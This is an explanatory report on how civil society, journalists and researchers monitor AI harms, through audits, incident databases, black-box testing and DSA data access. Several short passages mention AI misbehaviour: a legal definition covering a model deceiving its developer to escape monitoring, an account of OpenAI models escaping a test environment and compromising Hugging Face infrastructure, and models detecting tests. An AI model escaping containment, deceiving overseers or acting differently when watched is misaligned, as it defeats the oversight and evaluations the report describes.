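# Monitoring AI harms from outside the regulator: civil society audits, incident reporting and their role in governance

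## Who watches AI from outside the regulator, and why is it needed?

Outside monitors of artificial intelligence are charities, academics, journalists and volunteers who look for harm from AI systems that people already use. They neither regulate the companies they examine nor take payment from them. Some test a product by giving it inputs and studying the outputs, some collect complaints, and some keep public records of failures.

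Lawmakers have also been making rules for AI systems after release. The EU's AI Act requires companies to monitor high-risk systems and report serious incidents. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) finds that the US government's voluntary risk framework and European data protection law also rely on monitoring and notification, but that researchers have rarely checked whether these duties take effect when a deployed system hurts someone. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) describes civil society as leading the monitoring of released systems with limited capacity, and argues that governments should take over.

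### The people who do it

AlgorithmWatch, a campaign and research non-profit in Berlin, audits the algorithms of large platforms without a contract from them, as does AI Forensics, another European non-profit. AlgorithmWatch draws on that experience when it lobbies in Brussels.

Companies rarely give academic auditors access to their commercial models, so auditors often have to study substitutes. Ryan Steed and Aylin Caliskan, for instance, studied bias in an open-source image generator. Other researchers later found similar problems in commercial products, as Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI auditing* (Steed co-wrote both papers).

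The best-known example from journalism is ProPublica, a non-profit American newsroom. In 2016 it obtained the risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county and checked the predictions against criminal records for the following two years. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reports that early audits of criminal risk scores and face recognition fuelled advocacy and sometimes led to changes in the systems themselves.

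Volunteers maintain the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Anyone can submit a case, and editors check it before adding it. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found in *From Incidents to Insights* that most submitters have sent only one report, while a handful have sent hundreds. The top submitters are current or former editors. Several editors work in research organisations. The affiliations listed in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) include UL Research Institutes and Georgetown University.

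Users also report AI harms. In 2023 Sharon Maxwell, who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association offered to people seeking help. It gave her dieting advice. She described the experience on Instagram, and the association took the chatbot offline.

### External and contracted audits

Much of this work consists of audits. Birhane and colleagues define an audit as an independent assessment of a named target, against stated expectations, with the aim of holding someone accountable. This definition excludes papers about fairness in hypothetical models, because they have no named target, and tests by the engineers who built the system, because they aren't independent.

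An external auditor has no contract with the company it examines, whereas a contracted auditor does, often because a law requires the company to hire one. The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law, requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services and to pay for an audit every year. Contracted audits have no agreed name. Birhane and colleagues call them "internal" even when a separate firm carries them out, AlgorithmWatch calls them "second-party", and the DSA calls them "independent".

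A contracted auditor has access to the client's internal systems, staff and data, but is also paid by the client. In their joint statement, *A diverse auditing ecosystem is needed to uncover algorithmic risks*, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics warn of "audit capture", in which auditors go easy on a client to keep a lucrative contract. They say this still happens in financial auditing. Both groups would benefit from the remedies they propose, which include money for non-profit auditors, but Ojewale and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, also warn that audits by people close to the company can produce false assurance.

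External auditors choose what to investigate and have no client to please. However, Birhane and colleagues describe external auditors who struggle to get the information a thorough investigation needs and have little protection if the company retaliates. Nobody supervises their methods either, so a company that dislikes the result can easily dispute it on that basis. Contracted auditors can examine nearly everything, but they tend to check for compliance and limit the client's liability.

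### The four stages of an audit

Birhane and colleagues divide an audit into discovering the harm, naming the standard, measuring, and communicating the result. Suppose several employers use the same AI tool to screen CVs, and rejected applicants compare notes and suspect that the tool marks women down. An auditor then has a tool to examine, a group it may be harming, and a suspected harm.

Next the auditor needs a standard. It can be as general as a published set of AI principles or as specific as the "four-fifths rule" in US employment practice, which treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the most successful group's. The auditor then measures the tool's results against that standard. If the tool passes 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 equally qualified women, the ratio is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70, and the tool fails the four-fifths rule. Finally, the auditor has to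 report the result to someone who can act on it, whether the employers, the vendor, a regulator or the public.

Toolmakers have put most of their effort into the middle of this process. Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and sorted 390 audit tools into a finer, seven-stage version of the same scheme. Only 45 of the tools helped with discovering harms, a category that includes hotlines, bug bounties and incident databases. Tools for communicating results or pressing for change were also much scarcer than tools for evaluation. This imbalance matters because evaluators can only test for harms that somebody has already thought of.

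### What counts as an AI incident

An audit examines a system, while an incident report describes something that happened. People who collect incident reports disagree about what they should cover. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. A year later, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that definitions still differed on whether to include events that could have caused harm but did not.

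The AI Incident Database defines incidents broadly. Its current editors' guide, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. A danger that has not yet led to such an event is classed separately, as an "issue". One AI Incident Database post gives the example of research showing that small changes to street signs can fool machine learning systems, a weakness that nobody had yet exploited.

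*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event that leads to actual harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that "could plausibly lead" to one of these is an AI hazard, a category that includes near misses.

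The EU AI Act defines "serious incident" but not "incident" on its own. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

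In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses AI software to rank arriving patients by urgency, and the software rates a man with early appendicitis as low risk. The table compares how the three definitions apply to five things that could happen next.

| What happens next | AI Incident Database | OECD | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visitor who happens to be a doctor notices him and gets him treated in time | Incident (near harm) | Hazard | Not a serious incident |
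| The software detects its own mistake and corrects the rating | Usually not an incident | Arguably a hazard | Not a serious incident |
| He waits three extra hours in pain, then recovers as he would have anyway | Incident, if a public source documents the harm | Incident | Probably not a serious incident |
| His appendix bursts and he spends an extra week in hospital | Incident | Serious incident | Serious incident |
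| Nobody links his delay to the software, but a study finds that it underrates patients of his ethnic group in forty hospitals | Issue, unless the study identifies specific events | Incident, if the pattern harms health or violates rights | Possibly a serious incident, as a breach of fundamental rights law |

Some of these cells depend on fine distinctions. Atherton and McGregor accept a near harm only when something independent of the system prevented the injury, so the visitor's intervention qualifies but the software's self-correction does not. If the visitor were instead a nurse whose job was to check every rating, the answer would be debatable, because the guide allows human operators and workflows to count as part of an AI system.

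The burst appendix is easier to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) illustrates indirect causation with almost the same case, in which a patient is wrongly classed as low risk and the doctor then misses the condition. It also counts a prolonged hospital stay as serious harm. But the company may not have to report an incident that meets the definition, because for software that is itself a medical device, the AI Act limits the reporting duty to breaches of fundamental rights.

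The forty-hospital study is probably the most important row in the table for outside monitors. It may describe more harm than all the other rows combined, yet under the broadest of the three definitions it is classed as an issue, because the database requires an identifiable event and a statistical pattern is not one. EU law could treat the same pattern as a serious incident, though the draft guidance would limit the rights clause to significant interference on a large scale.

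California and New York use another term, "critical safety incident", which covers only the most advanced general-purpose models and dangers such as injury resulting from the theft of a model. None of the five endings would qualify. The term does include one kind of event that need not have hurt anyone, in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

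Near misses matter because they show where the next injury may come from. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect them systematically, but found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

### Why companies and regulators miss harms

Only someone who compared the software company's logs with the hospital's files could have noticed the harm to the man with appendicitis. The logs would contain his symptoms and the answer "low risk", which the system returned promptly and without a technical error. The hospital's files would contain the operation. Sidhu and colleagues describe this as a general problem with AI products, because the signs of an incident are scattered among developers, cloud providers, partner companies and application makers, and none of them sees everything.

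Automated monitoring does not close the gap, because it detects only what it is set up to detect. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an alert from Microsoft's systems that goes off when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. A fluent wrong answer does not count towards that threshold, because the call itself succeeded. AI companies also run classifiers that screen prompts and outputs for harmful or prohibited content, followed by slower reviews of stored logs, but a wrong answer such as "low risk" is not prohibited content. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that some harms spread thinly over many people can be detected only through reports from those affected.

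The best evidence on this comes from the same Microsoft study, in which Chen and colleagues examined who or what reported incidents between June 2020 and February 2024. Their records included hundreds of thousands of incidents in generative AI services. People reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in the company's other cloud services. The monitors for the generative AI services also had a higher false alarm rate, 11.0% against 3.8%.

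Sidhu and colleagues rightly cite the 38.3% as evidence of systemic gaps in automated detection, but it does not measure what outsiders contribute, because the "people" include Microsoft's own engineers as well as customers. The incidents are service failures, mostly slowdowns and failed deployments, not discrimination or injury. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, with monitors adapted from other kinds of software, and the data end in early 2024, so the share may well have fallen since. The most relevant finding is that 14.5% of the severe incidents the study analysed more closely involved "invalid inference", meaning the model ran but produced bad output. Chen and colleagues say that users often discover these. If a company with full access to its own servers needs customers to tell it that a model is producing nonsense, it is unlikely to detect on its own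 that a model is subtly unfair.

The Commission's draft guidance presents serious incident reports as an early warning system for regulators. But the reports come from providers, and a provider's deadline starts only when it becomes aware of the incident, so regulators will not learn from a provider about incidents it has overlooked.

The system can work when the company notices an incident and is willing to disclose it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) recount in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI itself disclosed this to the EU's AI Office, but they doubt that the Act would make every similar event reportable. The Commission still looked first to developers after that summer's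 hacking incidents. Its officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their own systems, Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

### From a finding to a change

Outsiders who find a harm can't order a fix, so they depend on others to act. Someone has to detect the harm, document it well enough to withstand a denial, publish it, and report it to an authority, and then the authority or the company has to act. The process can fail at any of these steps, though some cases skip one. Maxwell didn't need a regulator, because the association ran its chatbot in public, under its own name, for people whose trust it depended on. An Instagram post would put less pressure on a vendor whose software ranks patients or CVs out of public view.

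## How do outsiders measure harm in a system they do not control?

A company can dismiss one bad answer from its chatbot as a fluke. To show a pattern, outsiders have to collect many outputs, decide which ones are harmful and rule out other explanations, usually without seeing the code or the records of who used the system. Testing a system using only its inputs and outputs is called black-box testing.

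Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre have sorted such studies by purpose. Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues (2025), in *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?*, started from 300 publications and picked 40 for close reading. They describe four kinds of study:

- Risk-uncovering studies expose a harm that nobody was looking for. They start when someone stumbles on odd behaviour. Users of Booking.com, for example, noticed that the site inflated low review scores, submitted different scores to check, and made the problem known.
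- Reverse-engineering studies work out which inputs drive a system's behaviour. Boeker and Urman ran pairs of matched TikTok accounts, varied details such as language and location, and found that following an account changed the recommendations most.
- Interface design studies look at how buttons and layout steer people. Munn and colleagues concluded that YouTube's comment section rewarded provocation, because the comments that drew most engagement rose to the top and a downvote did not cancel an upvote.
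- Risk-measuring studies put a number on a harm that somebody has already identified.

Measuring a risk takes the most planning. When Hussein, Juneja and Mitra studied conspiracy theories on YouTube, they first decided to count misleading videos among the recommendations and to vary factors such as the viewer's age, gender and watch history. They ran automated accounts with those profiles and kept the browser and cookies constant, so that neither could explain a difference in the results. People then labelled the recommended videos by fixed rules, and the researchers tested whether the differences were larger than chance would produce.

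### Scripted queries and test accounts

The simplest way for an auditor to test chatbots is to write a set of questions, send them to each product, establish the correct answers from reliable sources, and score the replies. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) followed roughly this order to study AI answers to US election questions. The same approach works for other kinds of AI. In the 2018 Gender Shades study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru gave commercial face analysis software photographs whose correct labels they already knew.

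Auditors can use scripted queries to prove that a product gave a particular answer on a particular day. They can also repeat a question enough times to measure how often the product gives that answer, or change only a name or the language to test whether that detail affects the answer. These queries can't show how many people ask the question in real life or what they do with the reply.

Results also go out of date. A study led by Sarah Cen of some 16 million chatbot responses about the 2024 US election found that the traits models associated with each candidate shifted over the campaign (Fortune, 2025). After Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, Biden's scores fell for almost every adjective except "incompetent". The researchers did not claim that the news caused the shifts, but a description of the models based only on tests in June would have been wrong by August.

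Social media feeds depend on the user's history, so auditors build histories with test accounts, which Panigutti and colleagues call "sock-puppets". Scripts can run hundreds of these accounts, each differing in one respect, which helps isolate causes. But scripts don't behave much like people. An account that watches every diet video to the end may reach harmful material faster than any real teenager would, so the experiment shows that a feed can lead to such material but gives little evidence of how many teenagers reach it. People can run the accounts by hand, which is more realistic but slower. Some test accounts also post content or buy advertisements, which can affect real users and so raises an ethical problem that passive viewing does not.

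### Scraping and donated data

Other methods collect what a system has already produced. A scraper is a program that visits public web pages and copies selected parts, such as the text of a comment and its date. Jiang and colleagues scraped YouTube comments to test whether moderators treated left-leaning and right-leaning videos differently. They had to account for how much hate speech and engagement each video attracted, since moderators should remove more comments from a video that receives more abusive ones.

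Scraping does not require the company's cooperation, though it faces legal limits and terms of service often forbid it. A page redesign can break the program overnight. The larger limitation is that a scraper collects only what is public when it runs. It misses private messages and posts that moderators have already deleted, and it usually can't capture how many people saw a post. When there is too much material to copy in full, researchers have to estimate totals from a sample, as they did with the sexualised images that the chatbot Grok posted on X.

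Many platforms also offer an application programming interface (API), through which outside software can request data. Using an API is tidier than scraping, but the company decides what data to supply. Panigutti and colleagues note that platforms have recently restricted this access, and that some supply only totals that are too coarse for studying risks.

Data donation avoids both problems by collecting data from users. Volunteers install a browser extension that records what a platform shows them, or they use their right under European data protection law to request their own data and pass it on. The donated data show what real people received, including personalised and private material that no scraper could reach.

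People who donate data differ from people who don't. They may be more technically confident or more suspicious of the platform. Donated data are also weak evidence about causes. If a volunteer's feed is full of extreme videos, the recommendations may have led the volunteer to them, or the volunteer may have searched for them. A test account could separate these explanations, so the methods work best together. Most of the studies that Panigutti and colleagues reviewed combined several methods.

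### Records and code from public bodies

Outsiders can also use freedom-of-information requests, which work mainly against governments and which Panigutti and colleagues, writing about online platforms, did not cover. A reporter identifies an agency that uses an algorithm, requests the documents behind it, appeals if the agency refuses, and tests whatever the agency releases. The documents may be only a contract and a manual. With luck, they include records of individual decisions or the model itself, which let the reporter examine the system more closely than any black-box tester can.

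### COMPAS and the two meanings of fairness

The best-known audit of this kind is ProPublica's study of Florida risk scores, now ten years old. The scores came from COMPAS, a product that rates defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. US courts used it in bail and sentencing decisions. ProPublica obtained the scores from Broward County through a public records request and counted a score of 5 or more as "higher risk".

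| ProPublica's figures | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the two error rates in the middle of the table. Among people who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, pointed to the bottom row in reply. It argued that a higher-risk score meant nearly the same likelihood of rearrest for both groups, and that ProPublica's error rates did not account for the groups' different rearrest rates. Northpointe also objected to grouping medium scores with high ones.

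Both sides had done their sums correctly. The trouble is that no imperfect score can satisfy both measures when the groups have different rearrest rates, as Alexandra Chouldechova showed soon afterwards. (Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a closely related result.)

A made-up example with two groups of 1,000 people shows why. In group A, 500 people will be rearrested, and in group B, 400 will. Suppose in each group the score flags 60% of the people who will be rearrested, and 60% of the people it flags are rearrested, so it meets Northpointe's test exactly.

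- In group A the score correctly flags 300 people. If they make up 60% of everyone flagged, it has flagged 500 people in total, 200 of them wrongly. That is 200 of the 500 who will not be rearrested, or 40%.
- In group B it correctly flags 240 people and so flags 400 in total, 160 of them wrongly. That is 160 of 600, or 27%.

A group's false positive rate equals p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × S, where p is the share of the group that is rearrested, V is the share of flagged people who are rearrested, and S is the share of rearrested people whom the score flagged. If p differs between two groups, then V, S and the false positive rate cannot all be the same in both.

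The Broward data could not settle whether COMPAS was fair, and someone had to decide which error mattered more. A defendant who would never have reoffended has good reason to care about the false positive rate, while a judge reading a score wants it to mean the same thing for everyone. Auditors therefore have a practical reason to name their standard before they measure.

Rearrest is an imperfect measure of reoffending. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the "correct answers" in the table are skewed. In 2019 the economist Matias Barenstein also found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept people in its two-year sample who should have been dropped, which inflated the overall rearrest rate from about 36% to 45%. The error had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding stood. Barenstein could check the work only because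 ProPublica had published its data.

### Rebuilding Rotterdam's fraud model

ProPublica had the scores but not the software that produced them. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom in the Netherlands, spent two years seeking the training data, model file and code of a government risk-scoring system (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). Its reporters made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries and had to argue or appeal in almost all of them.

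Rotterdam gave Lighthouse Reports the most information. The Dutch city used a machine learning model built by the consultancy Accenture to score roughly 30,000 people on welfare for their risk of fraud, and officials consulted the scores when choosing whom to investigate. Some people only had to show bank statements or proof of address. Others received home visits in which, Lighthouse Reports says, investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes. Small errors in paperwork could lead to benefit cuts or large repayment demands.

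Lighthouse and the magazine Wired rebuilt the system and tested how it scored people. With a working copy of a model, an investigator can change one detail in a person's record, such as gender, and see how much the score changes. The reporters could not have done this from outputs alone, because the city did not publish anyone's score. In their article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site, they concluded that the model was inaccurate and discriminated by gender and ethnicity. Much of the ethnic effect came through language skills, which are a proxy for ethnicity in a city with many immigrants.

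This is stronger evidence of what the model did than a black-box test could provide, but it is weaker evidence of what happened to people, because a score was only one step towards an investigation, and not every investigation ended in a penalty. Retellings can lose that distinction. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, praised the work but wrote that the city used the algorithm to deny benefits to tens of thousands of people, when that was the number of people the model had scored.

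A fraud model's accuracy is hard to judge because the model learns from past investigations. If caseworkers used to look harder at single mothers, for example, they will have found more irregularities among them.

The city had also paused the model in 2021, before the story came out, as the article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund site acknowledges. It did so after government-backed auditors found that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of the data risked producing biased results. The journalists later demonstrated the bias that the auditors had identified as a risk.

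Feathers recounts that Rotterdam officials sent reporters key information by accident and that most municipalities disclose less. Rotterdam is therefore a poor guide to how common such discrimination is. Reporters studied a city that released its files, and cities with something worse to hide may well have withheld theirs.

### Asking seven chatbots how to vote

In autumn 2026 a US nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned a test of seven AI products ahead of the midterm elections: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) gives the interim results. By late October the consultancy that ran the test had gathered 151,872 answers about candidates and voting rules in 63 close races.

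NPR, the US public radio network, reported in November that 14% of October's answers on voting logistics, such as deadlines and registration, were wrong or outdated. The precise figure was 13.9%, based on a sample of October answers rather than all 151,872. Fewer than half of those errors, or 5.9% of the logistics answers, could have made someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Across all types of question, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error.

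Error rates also varied widely among the seven products. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The average is a poor measure of the typical voter's risk unless it weights each product by how many voters use it.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that its results on the web interface were similar. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers.

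Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle. A consumer chatbot combines a model with instructions, search tools and safety features, and a developer who connects to the model directly may not get all of these. In January 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers and other experts tested five AI models through developer interfaces, and the organisers wrote in the Las Vegas Sun that these interfaces do not always give the same answers as the web versions. If the nonprofit's web results were comparable, the objection is much weaker. Sending identical questions through both routes on the same day and publishing the paired answers would settle the matter.

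Even the web version keeps changing. In an update dated 20 October, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT was now using voting information compiled with state and local officials. An answer collected on 5 October may therefore come from a version that no longer existed on Election Day. Results also depend on the model. States United's *AI and Elections* cites a study for The New York Times in which the rate of unsupported answers in Google's AI Overviews ranged from 37% to 56% across models.

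The choice of questions also limits the results. The consultancy took its prompts word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which was a sensible way to avoid inventing trick questions. However, people may type three words into a search box but a whole paragraph into a chatbot, including their county and circumstances. All 63 races were competitive. A separate set of questions covered only political attacks on Democratic candidates, in ten races, so its results cannot show whether the products treat attacks on Republicans the same way.

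Different question sets produce very different error rates:

- In the 2024 test, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, most of the experts who rated an answer judged it inaccurate about half the time. One model said that Californians could vote by text message.
- In May 2026 Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) described a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers on elections contained a factual error.
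- The nonprofit's October figure for voting logistics was 14%.

Models have improved a great deal since 2024, but these tests used different products, questions and definitions of an error, so they can't show how much of the drop in these numbers is real.

A test that counts only wrong answers can also make a product look better than it is, because it leaves out refusals, which give users no false information but don't tell them what they need to know. When the nonprofit asked about voting in Spanish, 32% of attempts ended in a refusal, a malfunction or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

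### Fifty members of parliament, or eight?

The audit with the widest gap between headline and evidence concerns deepfake pornography, which is sexual imagery made with AI from a real person's likeness. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) on 200 websites between 26 and 30 September 2026. The sites were known for deepfake pornography, "celebrity leaks" or candid images of women in public life. The researchers built ten custom Google search engines, each covering 20 sites, and collected the results through Google's API instead of visiting each site. They did not download or store any images.

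Their headline was that deepfake pornography had affected 50 MEPs, 46 of them women, or about one in six women in the Parliament. The text defines this more carefully as MEPs "depicted in or associated with" such material. They sorted the search results into five categories:

| What the search found | MEPs |
|---|---|
| Manipulated sexual images, live on the site | 8 |
| A page about the MEP with a link to a "nudifier", an app that makes fake nude images | 22 |
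| An active page under the MEP's name, source photographs, or a forum request for images | 11 |
| A search result that leads to nothing findable; the content may have gone or may never have existed | 37 |
| A leftover search result from a site that has been taken down | 26 |

The categories add up to 104 because many MEPs appear in more than one. Live manipulated images were found for eight MEPs, all women, or about one in 35 female MEPs rather than one in six.

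The table doesn't show how many of the 50 MEPs had only dead search results. The three categories with live pages cover at least 22 people (if everyone in the two smaller categories is also in the largest) and at most 41 (if nobody is in more than one), so between 9 and 28 MEPs had no live page. For some of them there may never have been an image, since disreputable sites put politicians' names on empty pages to attract visitors from search engines.

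The other 42 cases still matter. A page that sets an MEP's official portrait beside a link to a nudifier encourages visitors to abuse her. Dead results point to a different kind of failure. In late September, Google still returned results for ten MEPs from CFAKE, a site that had been seized in June. The term "affected" covers all of these problems, although they need different remedies.

The number of MEPs with deepfakes online may well be higher than eight. The search could find only images posted under an MEP's name, on pages of those 200 sites that Google had indexed, so it would have missed any in private messaging groups or with no name attached. The audit found eight clear cases and many further signs of demand, but nobody knows the total.

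### When an AI model does the labelling

Eight people can check 720 names, but reading 150,000 chatbot answers is much harder, so auditors with large collections often label a sample by hand or have an AI classifier label everything. A classifier that seems accurate can still produce a badly wrong total when the harm is rare.

Suppose 2% of 1,000 answers are harmful, and a classifier labels 95% of harmful answers and 95% of harmless ones correctly. It will flag 19 of the 20 harmful answers and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. The auditor will count 68 flags and report a harm rate of 6.8%, more than three times the true rate.

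The standard correction is true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1). Sensitivity is the share of harmful items that the classifier catches, and specificity is the share of harmless items it does not flag. In the example, this gives (0.068 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.02, the correct 2%. To find these two rates, auditors first need people to label a random sample. They also need to check each group separately, because a classifier that makes more mistakes in Spanish than in English can create a false gap between the languages or hide a real one.

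Companies also have difficulty measuring harm in their own systems. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, and says that requests breaking the company's election rules appeared in about 0.002% of US conversations. In a sample of 250,000, that would be about five conversations. A classifier that wrongly flagged one conversation in 1,000 would produce about 250 false alarms, so a figure that small depends heavily on how carefully someone checked the flags.

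### Missing base rates

None of the outside tests described so far can measure how many people a chatbot misled. That number depends on the error rate and on exposure, which here means how many people asked and how many of them relied on the answer.

Exposure can change quickly. In *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), Anthropic reports that the share of US conversations on its consumer app that concerned elections or voting rose from about 0.51% in the week it studied before the midterms to more than 5% on Election Day.

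Outsiders can estimate how often a chatbot gives misleading answers, but only the company knows how many conversations the chatbot has. Suppose a chatbot has ten million US conversations a day, a tenth of its election conversations are about voting logistics, and 5.9% of those contain a misleading answer. If 0.51% of all conversations are about elections, about 300 conversations a day could mislead someone. If 5% are about elections, the number is nearly 3,000, even though the chatbot is just as accurate.

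Outside audits also often lack a comparison. If 14% of a chatbot's answers on voting are wrong, it matters whether voters would get more accurate answers from an ordinary search engine or a neighbour. Panigutti and colleagues recommend a baseline for experiments on platforms, and chatbot audits need one for the same reason. A chatbot that is wrong less often than the alternatives can still mislead many people, but that is a stronger reason to fix it than to restrict it.

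Some companies have begun to share usage data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of labs hold the data on real use and that public datasets skew towards casual conversations. In its pilot programme, three outside research groups designed their own studies and analysed the results, but Anthropic ran the data collection and gave them only aggregate figures.

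## What access do outside investigators have, and what stops them?

AI companies withhold more than usage figures. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments of AI rely on public information and public products.

### What each level of access adds

Suppose again that an auditor suspects a CV-screening tool of marking women down.

| Access | What the auditor can do |
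|---|---|
| The public product | Submit a few hundred pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, and compare the results |
| A developer interface | Submit tens of thousands of pairs automatically, if possible to a fixed version of the model |
| Usage data | Count how many real women the tool rejected, and for which jobs |
| Model internals | Trace which parts of a CV lower the score, and search for inputs that trigger the bias |
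| Company documents and staff | Learn whether the vendor knew about the bias and what it did about it |

The first two rows describe black-box access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than that access.

Part of the problem is that a limited number of test prompts can miss rare failures. If an auditor sends a chatbot 10,000 prompts and gets no harmful answers, the true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. (The chance of 10,000 clean answers would then be 0.9997^10,000, or about 5%.) At that rate, a product with ten million conversations a day would have about 3,000 failures daily. The estimate also applies only to prompts like the ones the auditor sent. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a particular phrase, ordinary prompts will probably never reveal it.

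An auditor with access to the model's internals, which Casper and colleagues call white-box access, can search more systematically for prompts that break the safeguards. Gradients, which measure how a small change in each part of the input would shift the output, help the auditor find the prompts most likely to work. The auditor can also fine-tune a copy of the model, meaning train it a little further, to check whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it. Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and internal test results, which helps an auditor decide where to look. For example, if the records show that the developer never tested the product in Spanish, the auditor can test that first.

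*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, while accepting that some audits need more. It argues that black-box access lets auditors test the actual system as often as they like, without needing to understand its design. It also claims that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, which goes too far. Anthropic objected to the election test because a developer interface and a consumer product can behave differently, and developers have since reported that some models can detect when they are being tested.

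Some developers now give outside assessors more than black-box access, usually under private contracts. Brundage and colleagues report that the public rarely sees the terms, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. They propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more non-public information and assess the company as a whole. The top two levels are not yet feasible. An auditor at the highest level could rule out significant deception by the company. Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in this market growing.

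Outsiders can read some company documents without a contract. The DSA requires very large platforms to publish their risk assessments and audit reports. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a searchable public library that Tech Policy Press built from these documents. But companies may redact the reports before publication. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics asked the EU to let approved researchers see the unredacted versions (*The DSA’s Delegated Acts should strengthen a diverse auditing ecosystem*, 2023).

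### How researchers request platform data under the DSA

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to get platform data. In the simpler one, they ask the platform for data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. People at non-profits can use this route if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and ask only for what their study needs.

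The other route leads to data that the platform keeps private, and only a "vetted researcher" can use it. European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) and Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator, set out the procedure:

1. The researcher picks a designated platform or search engine, generally one with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and a systemic risk to study, such as illegal content or harm to elections or children.
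2. The researcher writes an application that meets seven criteria. On top of the conditions for public data, the applicant must belong to a research organisation, study a systemic risk or the measures against it, and promise to publish the results free of charge.
3. The application goes to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, either where the researcher works or where the platform has its EU base. The regulator in the platform's country decides. For most large platforms that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.
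4. Within 80 working days, the regulator either sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data or tells the researcher why it won't. It can extend the deadline.
5. The platform can ask for changes, for example because the data do not exist, and can propose mediation. It may also be able to challenge the whole request under Irish law, as a law firm's summary on Mondaq points out.
6. If the request stands, the researcher receives the data or analyses them inside a secure system without taking a copy.

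EU law's definition of a research organisation includes some non-profits whose main purpose is research, but a newsroom or a volunteer would struggle to qualify.

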